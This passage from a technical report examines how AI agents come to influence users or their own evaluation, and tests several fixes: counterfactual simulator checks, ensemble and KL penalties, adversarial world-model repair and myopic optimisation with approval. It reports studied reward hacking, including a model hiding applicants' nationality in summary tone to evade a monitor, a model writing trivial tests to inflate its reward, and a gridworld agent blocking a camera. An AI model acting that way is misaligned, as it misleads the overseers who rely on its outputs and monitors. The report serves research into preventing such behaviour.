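Designers can test for a restored incentive by removing the action's effect on the protected variable, keeping its other effects, and checking whether the score falls. In a hand-built simulation, this may require changing only one setting. The recommender simulation has one number that controls how much users' interests grow with exposure and another that controls how much their loyalty grows with clicks. Setting the first number to zero and rescoring the same recommender would show how much of its score came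 from changing preferences. This test follows from the definition of a restored incentive but was not part of the published experiment. It could also expose an indirect incentive if the simulation let loyalty respond to users' changed preferences instead of the imputed ones, because changing preferences would then still raise the score by bringing more of those users back.

*MONA* includes a test based on the same idea. A language model reviews synthetic loan applications in two steps. It rewrites the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the rewritten text alone. The correct answer in the data always matches nationality but matches the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so a model that hides clues to nationality in the rewritten text will score higher. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality.

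The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost never set off the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using the applicants' nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality on each application and left everything else alone, including the answer that counted as correct, the score dropped sharply. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. A Welsh teacher who earned \$61,468 and spent \$61,113 had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while an English teacher with identical finances had "very little disposable income".

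The intervention revealed a dependence that the monitor had missed. Because this model can read nationality but can't change it, the test shows only that its decisions depend on nationality, not that influencing a person would benefit it. Testing for influence over real people is much harder, because nobody can remove a post's persuasiveness without changing the rest of the post.

A second simulator helps if it makes different mistakes. Designers train another agent against it, then score each agent in both simulators. This general check for model exploitation has not been published as a test for restored incentives, though Liang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a large world model with the chatbot's own. In the earlier example with 1,000 influencing plans, the winning plan had an average score of 1.30 and a true score of 0. A second simulator with equally large but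 independent errors would rank that plan above the harmless action only 0.6% of the time. If the two simulators' errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would do so slightly more than half the time.

Simulators fitted to the same data by the same method can also agree perfectly even if both are arbitrary. In the mace example with one proxy, minimum-norm training always attributes 10 of the 20 points of extra spending to mace skills. The designers should therefore deliberately build the second simulator differently. If they multiply the player's ranking by ten before training, the second simulator attributes only 0.2 points to mace skills. This disagreement shows that the data don't determine which simulator is right.

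The standard way to validate a predictive model is to compare its predictions with a randomised trial. Designers assign provocative and plain feeds at random, so that the two groups don't differ beforehand, and compare predicted clicks with real ones. This finds ordinary errors such as the overrated thumbnails. But the trial measures clicks after the feed has changed people's opinions, while the objective depends on how they would click if it hadn't, so the panda simulator with a refresh would pass perfectly. Passing also shows only that the simulator is accurate for the kinds of action in the trial, and an agent trained against it may behave differently, as happened with the bypassed tampering detector.

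### Separating the proxies or freezing them

Randomised data are much more useful when they separate the protected variable from its proxies. In the mace game, the designers lack data only on players who have mace skills and their original ranking. They could teach randomly chosen players the mace technique in a video with no defeat, then compare their spending with that of players who saw a longsword video. They never have to inflate anyone's ranking, because the simulation always holds it at its original value.

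Suppose arranging a mace match costs 2, as before, and spending has a standard deviation of 20. With 800 players in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 1, just enough to distinguish a gain of 2 from no gain. If the match cost 1, the designers would need 3,200 players in each group. They would also have to confirm that the video didn't change the ranking. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's finding that even some overlap helped a suitable reward model supports this approach. However, no experiment of this kind can settle questions about multi-step objectives that depend on what the same user would have done under two different actions.

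Designers can hold the proxies fixed without collecting new data, but the support for doing so is mostly arithmetic and small examples like Holtman's, which also show the legitimate gains the agent loses. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision. Freezing a variable may be more useful for diagnosis. If a suspicious plan's score drops sharply when designers temporarily freeze the user's vocabulary, they know to study that proxy in the next randomised trial.

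### Making the agent more cautious

Other corrections come from research on model exploitation. The experiments in this subsection and the next used simulated robots, games and puzzles, and none tested influence over preferences or a reward function.

One common method trains several models on the same problem and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The planner then subtracts a penalty where they disagree. Suppose three simulators predict 3, 4.5 and 6 clicks for the provocative feed from a user with unchanged opinions, and all predict 4 for the plain feed. The provocative feed averages 4.5, so the planner would choose it without a penalty. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to about 3.3, below the plain feed's 4.

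Spieler and Behnke calculate a penalty by multiplying the standard deviation of several value estimates by the average of those estimates, then by a coefficient of 0.01. They used that coefficient on all their tasks and got good results on 24 simulated control problems. In the feed example, this formula would subtract only 0.055 clicks and change nothing. Designers would therefore have to choose a new coefficient without knowing how wrong their simulator is.

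The penalty can also create a new incentive. If the three predictions were 1.5, 3 and 4.5, their average would be the correct 3, but the penalty would lower the feed's score to about 1.8. A version of the feed that did not change opinions would produce a familiar combination, so the predictions would agree and the score would return to 3. The agent would then have a reason to keep opinions from changing, much as it would under an impact measure. The penalty has no effect if every simulator divides the credit between the ranking and its proxies in the same way, because the predictions then agree.

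Short simulations limit how far errors can accumulate, and they worked well for Janner and colleagues. In the barging example, a one-step simulation would remove the incentive because the push earns nothing until the next step. But planners often add an estimate of all later reward at the end of a short simulation, as Spieler and Behnke's method does after three steps. If that estimate contains the leak, the push becomes worthwhile again. Without the estimate, the agent ignores every benefit that arrives after the simulation ends, including those its designers want.

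Designers can also penalise the agent for departing from a policy they trust. The usual penalty is a coefficient $c$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The best policy under this penalty takes each action with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{trusted}}(a)\, e^{\hat V(a)/c}.$$

Suppose the trusted policy takes an influencing action 1% of the time, and the simulator overrates that action so that it scores 0.5 points above the alternative. The agent then takes the action 1.6% of the time with $c = 1$, but 60% of the time with $c = 0.1$. The penalty weakens the agent's response to the incentive but doesn't remove the incentive. It also restrains useful discoveries just as much, and it offers no protection if the trusted policy already influences people.

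### Repairing the simulator

*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversarial agent to find errors in a world model and then trains the model to correct them. The model predicts video of the game Minecraft from a player's actions. The agent plays the real game and earns a reward when the model predicts the result badly. *PROWL* then trains the model on the agent's recordings, prioritizing failures the model hasn't yet learned to predict, and repeats the process. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to a policy trained on human play.

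To test whether the adversary mattered, they also gave the model the same amount of extra training on recordings from the human-like policy alone. The table shows the average errors on 300 human clips from three tasks absent from the model's training data.

| Model | Error in the latent state | Error in predicted motion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.651 | 28.2 |
| Extra training, ordinary recordings | 0.645 | 25.6 |
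| Extra training, adversarial recordings | 0.629 | 24.6 |

Most of the improvement in predicted motion came from extra training, while most of the improvement in the latent state came from the adversary. The gains were modest, and each setting was run only once. When the KL penalty was weak, the agent learned to thrash the camera about, which produced large errors but little useful data.

This method needs the real outcome to measure the error. In Minecraft, every action has an observable outcome, but nobody can observe how an unchanged user would have responded to a post that changed them. An adversary could improve a simulator's ordinary predictions, which its counterfactual predictions partly depend on, but only by trying strange posts on real people.

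Human judgement might fill the gap where outcomes are missing. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing people two imagined sequences of events and asking which is more realistic. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the log-probability that the model gives to the events in a sequence $\sigma$, training adjusts the model to make the human choices likely under

$$P(\sigma_0 \text{ preferred to } \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0)-\ell(\sigma_1))}}.$$

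People comparing the imagined sequences must be asked which is more realistic. If they were asked which does better at a maze, they might choose one in which the agent walks through a wall, and so reinforce the error. The method starts more of its imagined sequences where several models disagree, so that people label the predictions most likely to be wrong.

With 1,600 labels, targeted questions raised the share of correct predictions in 10 × 10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting points were chosen uniformly. In 20 × 20 mazes the advantage was smaller, at 94.9% against 93.2%. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, targeted questions improved the model, while uniformly chosen ones made it worse. But all the labels came from a program that knew the true rules. Each label also carries little information, so learning a model from scratch took about a million labels to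 match learning from 1,000 observed transitions.

For a path-specific objective, asking people which simulated sequence is more realistic could do harm. In one sequence, the agent might push a person who stays on the path, while in another the person falls into the river. Anyone would call the second more realistic, but the objective needs the first. Training on that answer would teach the simulator the leak that gives the agent an incentive to push. Designers could instead ask about the ordinary behaviour of the world and use separate code to impose the imputed value. Even then, judging whether an unchanged user would click 3 times or 4.5 is much harder than seeing that people don't walk through walls.

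### Approval instead of simulation

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the method that *MONA* introduces, needs no counterfactual simulator. At each step, the agent maximises

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent receives no credit for rewards that actually arrive later, so it has no incentive to set them up unless the overseer approves of the step that does so. Leaks in an imputed value, refreshed snapshots and unanswerable questions about one user with two histories don't arise, because nobody imputes anything.

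These experiments are closer to this report's problem than the control-task experiments, because the agents can influence their own evaluation. In one, a language model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code and earns reward if the code passes those tests. In the first step, it is rewarded for writing correct tests but not for writing thorough ones. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With the new method, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

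In another experiment, an agent in a gridworld was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and score twice. With approval from a good overseer and a one-step horizon, the agent behaved as intended, but the cheating returned with longer horizons. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, so a poor overseer gives designers a reason to use horizons long enough for cheating to return.

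As under decoupled approval, the overseer has to make the forecast, and if they accurately predict what influence would achieve, that can restore the original incentive. The agent also has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of the current step, so it still benefits from a flattering answer that wins immediate approval.

Using a simulator to help the overseer can undo the protection. *MONA* reports a test of this in the loan task, where a frozen copy of the model finished each application and its result served as the approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to it. Freezing the copy stopped the agent from coordinating with its future self, but the agent could still coordinate with the copy. The paper therefore recommends basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when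 someone plays it out.

This conflicts with the simulated hindsight of Liang and colleagues, who want evaluators to see outcomes so that a chatbot can't gain from false expectations. Hindsight makes it harder to mislead someone about a purchase, but withholding outcomes makes it harder to gain from a plan the overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* favours withholding them for future systems of superhuman ability and using other methods against deception within a single step. It accepts that an agent then can't learn a brilliant strategy whose value no overseer can see, and in January 2025 it advised against using the method on the systems of the time.

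A practical version would probably need a learned overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned overseers in the camera gridworld. Each has two classifiers, one that predicts intended behaviour and one that predicts cheating, and the approval is the difference between their outputs.

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
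| Exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| Best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original project's released results and the last from Heath's own pilot. The learned overseer prevented cheating in this run, but the agent usually failed to do the task at all. Cheating requires pushing two boxes into the hole and blocking the camera, which an agent that can't push in one box is unlikely to manage. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath says longer training might produce either competent behaviour or renewed cheating. One of the overseer's classifiers had also learned from examples to recognise cheating, an advantage the original method was designed to do without.
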